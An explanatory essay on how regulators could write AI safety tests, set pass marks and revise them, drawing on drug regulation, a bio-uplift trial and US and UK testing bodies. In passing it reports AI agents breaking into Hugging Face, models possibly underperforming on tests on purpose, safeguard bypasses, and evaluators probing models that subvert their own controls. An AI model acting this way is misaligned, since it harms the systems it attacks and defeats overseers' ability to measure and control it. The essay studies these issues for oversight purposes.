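# Whether regulators can specify AI safety tests in advance and revise them after deployment

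## What a safety test requirement is, and where AI rules stand

A safety test requirement is a rule that obliges a company to test a product for a particular danger and attaches a consequence to the result. For a crash-test rule, for example, officials choose an injury to prevent, a dummy to represent the driver, a speed and a barrier, and a maximum load on the dummy's chest. A manufacturer may not sell a car if the load in the test exceeds that maximum. A complete requirement specifies the hazard, the measurement, the procedure, the pass mark (the threshold for an acceptable result) and the consequence of failing.

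Governments have begun to adopt or debate rules of this type for the most capable artificial intelligence models. The people who wrote crash tests knew what a car was for, roughly how people died in one, and that next year's cars would be much like this year's. An official writing a test for an AI model may have no comparable knowledge, and the developer, the company that trains the model and decides on its release, holds much of the relevant knowledge.

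### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic's Mythos is an example; its cybersecurity abilities triggered a White House order on advanced AI in June 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by academics, policy researchers and staff of AI companies, defines the term more narrowly, as highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The paper uses "could" because many of its proposed precautions apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous, so choosing which models to test involves guessing what the tests will find. It acknowledges that the definition is too imprecise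 for a regulator to use, and suggests the amount of computing power used in training as a first stand-in.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what someone can make it do. For example, a tester might give a model a simulated company network and count how many steps of a break-in it completes. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, lists automated question sets and red-teaming among its methods. The question sets are broad but shallow, while in red-teaming, specialists spend time probing a model's abilities and trying to break its safeguards.

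*Premarket approval* means that a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about it. A firm cannot sell a new blood-pressure drug in the United States, for example, until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the drug's trial results. *Postmarket surveillance* is the collection of evidence about a product's harms after it goes on sale. For example, if a doctor reports that a patient on the new drug has developed liver damage, the regulator checks whether other doctors have seen the same thing.

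### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

Testers put three different questions to AI models, and a good deal of confusion in policy debates comes from running them together.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes its definition from philosophers: a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A model that fails a test may therefore lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not have shown it, perhaps because the testers worded the task badly or withheld a tool it needed. A success is easier to interpret, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a programming model from Meta, reports results from a test of virology know-how on which human experts scored 22 percent. Qwen3-Coder,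 a model tested for comparison, scored 25.7 percent, plus or minus 8 points, a range that includes the experts' score.

Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, out of the things it can do. For example, a model might be able to report its own mistakes but still hide them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without being explicitly taught and that conflict with the model's intended use. It assesses one propensity, honesty, by testing whether the model's answers contradict what it has learned. The report presents this as an initial step, and one measurement of one tendency gives little basis for a rule.

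Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around the models. In a safeguard evaluation, a tester tries to get the harmful answers anyway. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which focuses on large language models released between 2022 and October 2025, covers both safeguards and capabilities. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that safeguards had improved, but that every system the institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. All of those systems would have failed a legal requirement that safeguards be impossible to bypass. A usable pass mark would have to be based on something else, such as how much skill or time a bypass takes.

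How much each answer matters depends on the others. If a model cannot help anyone build a weapon, it matters little that its refusals are easy to evade. If it can, safety depends almost entirely on the refusals and filters, and on how the model tends to behave when nobody is attacking it. A legislature that only orders developers to "test for safety" lets them choose which question to test.

None of the three kinds of evaluation can yet show a regulator that a model is safe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. Testers who find a dangerous ability have shown that it exists, but if they find none, they have shown only that their methods did not reveal one in the time they had. The same document lists the detection of rare or suppressed abilities, which may not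 appear in a laboratory at all, as a problem for further research.

### Writing a test and correcting it

Whether regulators can specify AI safety tests involves two questions. The first is whether anybody can write a valid test, meaning one whose result tracks the harm it is meant to prevent, before knowing the product. The second is whether the regulator can correct the test after a harm has exposed a fault in it. The correction has to come quickly enough to matter and reach products that people are already using. For example, a stricter crash test protects only people who buy cars built to meet it, so protecting people who drive existing cars requires a recall.

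How thorough a safety test must be before release depends on what the regulator can do afterwards. A regulator who can detect harm within days and withdraw a product everywhere can start with a fairly rough test. If the regulator can no longer control the product once it is released, it has to rely almost entirely on the test before release, when it knows least.

Anderljung and colleagues listed "mechanisms to create and update safety standards" among the main things frontier AI regulation needs. They meant a standing process, open to AI researchers, safety experts, consumer representatives and others, that moves fast enough to keep pace with the technology. Developers would try out practices voluntarily, and the ones that worked would become standards and might eventually become law. The initial standards they proposed would have developers assess dangerous capabilities before release, let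 outside experts examine the model, base the release decision on the assessed risk, and repeat the assessment whenever significant new information emerges after release.

They acknowledged that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed in 2023. They wrote that a government that legislated too early risked fixing immature tests in place, so they made regular updating a priority. Their paper is a proposal and offers no evidence that such a process would work. Several of them also worked for companies that the rules would bind, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and the paper notes that not every listed author endorsed every claim. Still, it was an early call for what most later schemes have tried to provide, which is a test that regulators can enforce and later revise.

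### Why drugs and medical devices are the usual comparison

Companies in many industries need a government's permission to operate. Anderljung and colleagues list aviation, power generation, banking and drug manufacturing as examples. They compare a licence for releasing a frontier model to pharmaceutical regulation, under which a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. *Certified Safe* (2024) also draws on the FDA. It argues that governments should seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI, but that several preparatory steps should come first.

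The choice is reasonable because drug and device regulators have decades of practice at judging products from trials when nobody can judge them from the design. They also have the longest record of finding out afterwards that they judged wrongly. An aircraft engineer can calculate a great deal about a wing from the drawings, but a chemist can't work out from a new molecule's structure which patients it will injure, so it has to be tested on people under controlled conditions. AI models are more like the molecule. Their overall performance has tended to improve smoothly with more computing power and data, as Anderljung and colleagues describe, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or a certain kind of arithmetic, have sometimes appeared suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are.

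Device regulators have some experience with AI. By May 2024, the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use it, according to *Certified Safe*. But each of those devices has a declared medical purpose, such as flagging a suspicious spot on a scan, and testers can check the device against it.

Unlike a drug, a frontier model has no specific intended use, which is the most obvious weakness in comparing the two. One model writes contracts, tutors children, debugs software and answers questions about chemistry. The range of tasks it might do well is so large that Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing nearly impossible. A tester also cannot always recognise a harmful use from the task itself. Persuasive copy written for a company's internal newsletter may look the same as copy written for a propagandist's thousand fake posts. Medicine has a mild form of this problem, since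 doctors do prescribe drugs for conditions that no trial covered, but a drug still starts with a list of intended uses.

Unlike an approved drug, whose molecule stays the same, an AI model can also change after release. Its developer may retrain it on new data or connect it to a search engine, and customers may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own material. People can also discover new abilities or flaws in a model that hasn't changed. Users found that asking a language model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems, and years after OpenAI released GPT-3, one user found a meaningless string of letters that made it malfunction. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before discovering some of its abilities. A test result therefore describes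 the model as it was when tested, with the tools and techniques available at the time.

An AI model is also hard to recall once other people have copies of it. A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that make it work, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but within a week users had posted them on several websites. A drug regulator can have a medicine removed from pharmacies, but no authority can collect a file from every private machine that holds a copy, and safeguards added to later versions do not change those copies. Models can also be stolen before release, and the stolen copies are just as hard to recall. This is one reason Anderljung and colleagues suspected that a licence covering release alone might not be enough.

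An AI model can sometimes be recalled faster than a drug. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access over the internet can change or withdraw the model for every customer at once, which no drug company can do. But it cannot withdraw the knowledge that such a model is possible. Anderljung and colleagues report that DeepMind apparently had a stronger model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI announced it in May 2020, and that an open equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-folding system, took about two years. They warn that their examples are not necessarily typical, but the examples give a rough idea of how quickly a regulator would have to correct a test. It might have a week if the weights are out of the developer's control, and a year or two before other developers catch up if they are not.

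### The position in December 2026

At the end of 2026, AI developers' binding obligations come from the European Union and from American states. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models, and New York and California are among the states that have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). The June executive order set up a voluntary federal review, in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review a de facto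 licensing system. The government had still not published the framework when he wrote in mid-October. No US statute requires a regulator's approval before a model is released. At least one pending bill, the MONITOR Act, would require it, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. In early December, however, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in Congress on what a final law should contain.

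## The parts of a test, and how much of each can be fixed in advance

Lawmakers who want safety tests for AI models must decide how much of each test to write into law and how much to leave to regulators, standards bodies or developers. The answer differs for each of the five parts of a test requirement. A legislature can name a hazard in one sentence and leave the wording unchanged for decades, but instructions for testing a particular model may be useless a year later.

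### What the writer of each part has to know

Officials who name a hazard, such as a novice making a dangerous virus with a model's help, also need to explain how the harm would happen. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) write that the first assumption behind any evaluation is that the testers have thought of every relevant route to harm. They consider this defensible for misuse if testers can find every route that a malicious person would find, which is hard when that person works for a government. They are more doubtful about models that cause harm on their own, because a model may notice routes that no human has considered. A list of hazards becomes incomplete as models gain abilities, even though the hazards already on it go out of date slowly.

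The endpoint is the outcome that testers measure. Nobody can ethically test whether people can build a weapon, so testers measure a stand-in, which Barnett and Thiergart call a proxy task. Failing the proxy is evidence of safety only if a model that fails it also can't do the dangerous task. For example, a model that fails a test of writing new malicious software may still get into a company's network by tricking an employee out of a password. Whoever writes the endpoint therefore has to know the other ways a model could cause the same harm, and when somebody finds a new one, failing the proxy is no longer evidence of safety.

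The procedure covers how testers get the measurement, including which version of the model they use, which tools they give it, how many attempts they allow and how they try to draw out its full ability (elicitation). These choices can change the result considerably, and Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, found no protocols to guide them. For misuse tests, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more than the public gets, such as a version of the model without safety training. For tests of a model acting on its own, testers would have to get close to the limit of what it can do, even though it might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to show that testers have come close to that limit. The procedure also goes out of date faster than the other parts of a test, because any new prompting technique or tool can make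 last year's instructions too weak.

To set a pass mark, officials need to know how the measured result relates to the real harm, and what would happen without the model. If one novice in twenty succeeds with a model's help, that is alarming if nobody succeeds without it, but not if just as many succeed with a search engine. A pass mark can therefore go out of date when the alternatives improve, even if the model never changes.

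Of the parts of a test, the consequence of failing depends least on knowledge of AI. A legislature can forbid the release of a model that fails, and the ban will still make sense in ten years. Choosing a particular remedy in advance is harder. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says that experts disagree widely about which safety measures would be adequate for which dangerous capabilities.

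### Four forms of rule

Regulators can divide this work between themselves and companies in four main ways. For a factory that packs cooked chicken, a *prescribed method* requires the company to heat the meat to a set temperature for a set time. A *performance target* sets a maximum bacterial count for the finished packs and lets the company choose how to cook the meat. Under *management-based regulation*, the company must identify where contamination could get in, write a plan to prevent it and follow the plan. A *broad principle* requires only that the food be safe.

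*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studied company plans of this kind in food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that the approach can be effective. It suits a regulator who cannot write the method, because it gives the company much of the discretion. But officials have to step in at several stages of production, and it is often unclear what counts as good management. An official reading an AI developer's safety plan would also have difficulty judging what counts as good management.

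A performance target is attractive for AI because it lets the developer make the model safe in any way that works. But in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) found that the case for such targets was still "largely theoretical and conjectural", with little empirical research on how they perform. He urges regulators to compare how they would enforce each alternative. His example in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015) is the diesel scandal, in which Volkswagen fitted cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test was running.

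A regulator that sets a performance target still has to write a test. Schuett and colleagues class crash testing as principle-based, reasoning that carmakers only have to meet broad safety objectives. That is a fair description of carmakers' freedom to design the car, but the test itself is about as exact as a rule can be. The more freedom a company has over its design, the more the regulator relies on the measurement. For an AI model, a performance target requires an endpoint, a procedure and a pass mark, the three parts that regulators find hardest to write.

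### How specific a rule on evaluations should be

Schuett and colleagues propose choosing between these forms by placing each requirement on a spectrum from principle ("drive at a reasonable speed") to rule (a limit of 70 miles per hour). They treat requirements separately because a government can be strict about what developers report and loose about how they test.

They then ask four questions about how specific a requirement should be at most:

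- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- How closely do the companies' interests match the public's?

A poorly understood risk favours a principle over a specific rule, which may miss the danger or impose costs without any benefit. But a strong need for certainty usually favours a rule.

The legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary standards could fill in the detail. The choice between them depends on another four questions: what expertise and information each body has, how often the text will need updating and how hard that is, whether the body's interests match the public's, and whether anyone above it can oversee its work. Legislation usually takes longest to change, but voluntary standards can be slow too, especially if many parties have to agree.

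For model evaluations, Schuett and colleagues conclude that the requirement should stay abstract at all three levels, including voluntary standards, where the detail normally goes. They describe the field as "currently more art than science", without established best practices. A major reason for their conclusion is that the best elicitation technique can differ from one model to the next, and a developer's own staff know which techniques work on its models. The most abstract version of the rule would require companies to use adequate methods for testing their systems. A slightly more detailed version would name the types of capability to test, involve independent third parties and require developers to consider the results when deciding on release. But they think governments can already write specific rules about reporting, because officials know roughly what information they need and companies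 have commercial reasons to withhold it.

In this 2024 work, they explicitly assume, among other things, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They say that anyone who rejects those assumptions may prefer a regime with more rules. They also assume that market pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety, and they admit that this can undermine both principles and rules, since a developer may read a principle to suit itself or satisfy the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

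Their remedy is close oversight, with investigative powers, outside evaluators and perhaps regulators working permanently in developers' offices. Much of their case depends on that oversight, because if nobody in government can judge whether a method is "adequate", an abstract rule leaves developers to set their own tests.

Schuett and colleagues expect rules on AI to become more specific as knowledge grows. American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction. They began with detailed requirements and shifted towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. But the government at first knew more about nuclear technology than the industry did, because the military had developed it.

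### One rule at three levels of detail

A rule on AI help with biological weapons shows what each added level of detail requires. As a principle, the rule might be that a model must not give meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A legislature could pass that today and never amend it. But honest experts could disagree about whether a model complies, because there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is meaningful.

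As a performance target, it might require that *access to the model must not raise the share of novices who complete a set laboratory task to more than 1.5 times the share who complete it with the internet alone*. This version has an endpoint and a pass mark, but it doesn't specify who the novices are, how long they get or how certain the result must be. Whoever writes it must also defend the choice of task and the figure of 1.5.

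A full protocol settles those points, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed one. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety classifiers were switched off. Participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers registered the trial publicly before it began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group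 had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). That gives a ratio of 0.79, but with so few completions the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut novices' chances to about a quarter or more than doubled them.

Because the imagined limit of 1.5 falls inside that range, the models pass if the regulator has to prove that the true ratio is above 1.5, and fail if the developer has to prove that it is below 1.5. Hong and colleagues set success criteria for the participants but not for the models, because they were doing research and had no release decision to make. Participants could also switch between the three companies' models, so a regulator deciding on a single model would need a separate trial.

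The choice of endpoint also matters. In cell culture alone, 68.8 percent of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers broke the work into smaller steps, the group with language models did better on 21 of 22. In an analysis they had not planned, they also pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but a regulator who had chosen progress as the endpoint would have been more worried than one who had chosen completion.

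Even this protocol did not survive intact. The researchers revised several of its details during or after the eight weeks of laboratory work:

| Detail | Original version | Revised version | Timing and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy needed in the entry task before moving on | Within 5 percent | Within 10 percent, or ten days of attempts | Day 2, because few people were passing |
| DNA yield for an intermediate milestone | 5 micrograms | 1 microgram | Before the first sample, to match the capacity of the kit |
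| Virus output that counted as success | 100 billion copies per millilitre | 20 billion | After the trial but before the researchers knew who was in which group, because participants had received too little DNA |
| Statistical test | A test suited to larger counts | An exact test for small counts | Before the researchers knew who was in which group, because few people had succeeded |

These corrections are sensible, and Hong and colleagues disclose them. If a statute had set the original numbers, the researchers would have needed the legislature's permission to change them.

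The researchers could not correct the size of the trial. Based on pilot simulations, they had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the language-model group to finish the core tasks. Experts and practised forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12 and 27 percent. All of them greatly overestimated how well novices would do. As a result, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Writing a better protocol would have required knowing the novices' success rate, which this trial was the first to measure on this scale.

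The trial also took a long time. Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, about 22,000 hours of laboratory work in total. The laboratory phase alone lasted nearly twice the 30-day limit of the voluntary US federal review. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after the first session.

By then all three companies had released newer models. The trial had started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and the researchers added two newer ones in August. The paper cites documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which the participants had used. A regulator could have seen the results before publication, but not before the eight weeks ended.

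### Four qualities of a good evaluation

In a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, Paskov and colleagues propose four qualities that standards for evaluating general-purpose AI should promote. The paper had not completed formal peer review, but the qualities are still useful for checking the trial and the quicker tests that a regulator might prefer.

*Internal validity* means that a result is true of the test setting and does not come from a fault in the method. Many AI evaluations have weak internal validity. Rewording a question can change a model's score, and Paskov and colleagues cite a set of science questions that gave noisy results over ten runs. Hong and colleagues' trial is much stronger because it used random assignment and blind assessment, although its main result is imprecise because there were few completions.

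*External validity* means that the result holds outside the test. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta's safety evaluation of its Llama 3 model on this ground. Meta tested whether the model complied with harmful requests, but did not account for users cheaply removing its safeguards by fine-tuning.

A trial in a real laboratory should be a better test than written questions, on which leading models already outperform experts. But in their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40 percent of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. A determined group with more practice might get more out of the same models.

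*Reproducibility* means that others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. *Portability* means that different organisations can easily run the evaluation, for example by using shared software such as Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code and statistical plan, so others can check the calculations. Repeating the experiment is harder, because it requires a secure laboratory and about 150 novices who are available for eight weeks.

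A regulator is unlikely to get all four qualities from one test. An automated question set is quick to run anywhere, but its results are only weakly linked to real harm. The trial is more closely linked to the harm but far too slow to repeat for every model. Paskov and colleagues accept that reproducibility will not suit every evaluation, as long as its absence is justified. They also warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes this fast, and they propose a European taskforce of independent researchers to keep the standards up to date.

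### From the tested model to the next one

If testing takes longer than the gap between models, a regulator has to use the results from one model to judge its successor. Developers already do this in their safety plans by looking for *precursor* capabilities, lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. For instance, a model that can write simple programs will probably appear before one that can hide a back door in complicated software. If a precursor shows up, the developer stops until it has better precautions.

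Barnett and Thiergart's three assumptions about existing models concern routes to harm, proxy tasks and elicitation. They list seven more for forecasts about future models:

1. The testers have considered every route to harm open to the next models.
2. The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities.
3. A model cannot acquire the dangerous capabilities without the precursors.
4. The testers have drawn out the precursor capabilities fully.
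5. Enough additional computing power separates the precursors from the dangerous capabilities for testers to notice in time.
6. The testers are tracking everything that improves models, including data, algorithms and computing power.
7. Their forecasts from all this are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think the sixth may be feasible if developers have to report honestly. They say nobody can currently justify the third or the fifth rigorously, because researchers lack good methods for predicting the order in which abilities arise or the gap between them. For the seventh, forecasters would need a track record, which they don't have.

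They propose requiring developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind an evaluation, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. A regulator could require this without being able to write the test, so it would fit well with the abstract rules that Schuett and colleagues recommend. The published statement would look much like Hong and colleagues' discussion of their trial's limits.

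Barnett and Thiergart would also have the law stop development if an evaluation reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer's justifications are inadequate. They hold that several of the assumptions cannot be justified today, so a government that adopted the whole proposal would probably have to halt work on frontier models that rely on evaluations for their safety case. If it adopted only the disclosure requirement, it would learn where the evidence was weak but would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

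## The argument that regulators know too little to write the tests

A rule that makes developers justify their evaluations helps only if somebody in government can tell a good justification from a bad one. One doubt about government testing is that nobody there can. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Writing a valid test requires knowing how a model fails and how to draw the failure out.
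2. Developers hold that knowledge.
3. A regulator cannot obtain it in time.
4. A regulator's tests will therefore be invalid, because they measure the wrong thing, or empty, because they demand nothing definite.

The argument assumes that whoever enforces a test must also design it, but drug regulators enforce tests that companies carry out. It also assumes that somebody already knows how the model fails, and AI models have failed in ways nobody foresaw.

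### Putting the burden of proof on the developer

Testers who don't know how a model fails can easily look in the wrong place. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) quotes Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. He explains that if an agent books a flight, the older methods check whether it booked the right one and miss any serious mistake it made along the way.

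Tests can also come too late. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking a place inside AI companies at the time. Even so, a test just before release cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still training it.

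The FDA makes up for what it doesn't know by requiring companies to test their own drugs. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term *approval regulation* for compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and argue that the two powers strengthen each other. A drug company follows the regulator's views on good testing because it cannot sell the drug without acceptable results. It also tests more than it would by choice, since the regulator probably sets a higher bar than the company would. Because new drugs earn more than old ones, even a profitable company wants to be on good terms with the regulator when it submits its next drug. AI developers are always working on new models, so they would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with a regulator.

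FDA approval can still be useful when a drug company knows more about its product than the agency does. In Carpenter and Ting's 2007 mathematical model of approval, the firm starts with a more precise idea of its product's quality, but the regulator sees every experiment. Carpenter and Ezell admit that real companies sometimes see trial records that the regulator does not, though they think the model captures much of how approval works. The firm's initial advantage matters less if it can't hide a bad trial, and secret trials are difficult in the United States because a company needs the FDA's permission to study a new drug.

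An AI regulator could likewise name a hazard, such as a model helping novices make a virus, and refuse release until the developer shows that its model does not pose that hazard. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, examined the FDA as a template for AI oversight in its 2023 report *Safe Before Sale*. Carpenter and Ezell count the report among the proposals for FDA-style licensing.

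Under such a rule, officials still have to recognise a bad test, even though they don't have to invent one. A developer might report that its staff tried hard to get dangerous help from a model and failed. To judge that claim, an official has to know what trying hard involves.

### What the American testing body can find out

The closest the United States has to a body that could judge such evidence is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models but does not regulate them. The administration has since renamed it. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the new name, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical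 weapons.

It does this with very little money. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that the agency has about $15 million for the 2026 fiscal year, including part of a loan, and would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. At IFP's estimate of about $350,000 a year per technical employee, including overheads, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computers. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners.

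Government pay makes it hard for regulators to hire the expertise they lack. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee in July that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP bases its cost estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and expects senior researchers to require more.

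Companies also have far more computing power. Even the $84 million version of CAISI would spend less than $7 million a year on computing, by IFP's formula. Training one of the most capable models cost over $100 million in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*, which projected a cost of $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. Testing a model takes much less computing than training one, so the comparison exaggerates CAISI's disadvantage. But finding a model's full ability can take many attempts with different tools, and a developer can run more of them.

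CAISI has also had trouble keeping its leaders. The Associated Press reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April, that his successor resigned after a few months, and that there was still no permanent head in November. By then, officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described a plan to transfer three senior staff there. Staff accumulate knowledge of how particular models fail, and an agency loses some of it when they leave.

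Even so, CAISI has more access to models than its budget would lead one to expect. On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government evaluate their models before and after release. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, the kind of access that Barnett and Thiergart recommend for misuse tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with CAISI since the Biden administration, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI needs no agreement to evaluate a model whose weights are public. It assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, after its release in June.

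According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The British AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to find more vulnerabilities, with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments, and it may have found faults that never became public. Still, the British findings are good evidence that government testers can find faults in the newest models in time for the developer to report them. Whether a regulator can obtain the knowledge in time depends partly on its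 budget, and the $84 million that IFP asks for is about the price of one F-35 fighter.

### Getting inside the companies

A legislature could make today's voluntary disclosure compulsory by ordering developers to hand over their test results, including failed attempts, and the methods they used. But Carpenter and Ezell argue that developers are reluctant to share information about their models, and that some of what a regulator would want, such as detailed records of internal tests, may not exist. Drug regulation also shows that companies don't always carry out the tests they owe. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

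A regulator can make up for missing records by placing people inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access much like an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It says it cannot publish everything because some of the information would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Those are reasons against public disclosure, but they don't rule out showing the same material to an official bound to secrecy.

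OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One is with Apollo Research, which is sending six people into the company for four months, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes. They will look for attempts by models to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. To do so, they will examine four things:

- whether training rewards subversion
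- whether tests can provoke it
- whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models
- whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it

OpenAI sets limits on their access, but Apollo may explain publicly what those limits were.

An outsider without knowledge of the training process could hardly have framed those questions. But the companies still decide what outsiders can see. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays another of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one who does other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit the evaluators' access or drop their evaluations altogether.

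A law could remove that last weakness by giving government evaluators a right to the same access. This seems practical, since companies that guard their secrets closely have already agreed to it voluntarily. The government would also have to protect those secrets, and *Certified Safe* recommends that a regulator set up strict security for its information and staff before it begins approving models.

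### Secrets and shared ignorance

How much a regulator gains from access depends on whether anyone inside the company has the knowledge it needs.

Suppose a developer's engineers find that their model breaks into far more networks when it has a particular set of tools. Outside testers who don't know this will underestimate the model. Economists call this *information asymmetry*, where one party knows relevant facts that the other doesn't. People who argue that regulators know too little describe this problem, but it's also the easiest to correct because the engineers can write down their method. Regulators can learn it through a disclosure rule or from an evaluator working alongside the engineers. They then need the staff and computers to use it.

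By contrast, the break-in at Hugging Face made OpenAI realise that its existing safety assumptions were not strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A regulator with a complete copy of OpenAI's test plans would have had the same faulty assumptions. Disclosure rules can't fix this *shared ignorance*, and neither can handing the test to the developer, because the developer knows no more about the failure than the regulator does. More testing by people with different ideas about what could go wrong might help.

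Financial regulators have had the same trouble. Before the 2008 crisis, American authorities ran stress tests, which estimate how an institution would cope with a severe shock. According to Carpenter and Ezell, nobody tested for a large enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell expect AI red-teaming to have the same bias towards scenarios that people have already imagined.

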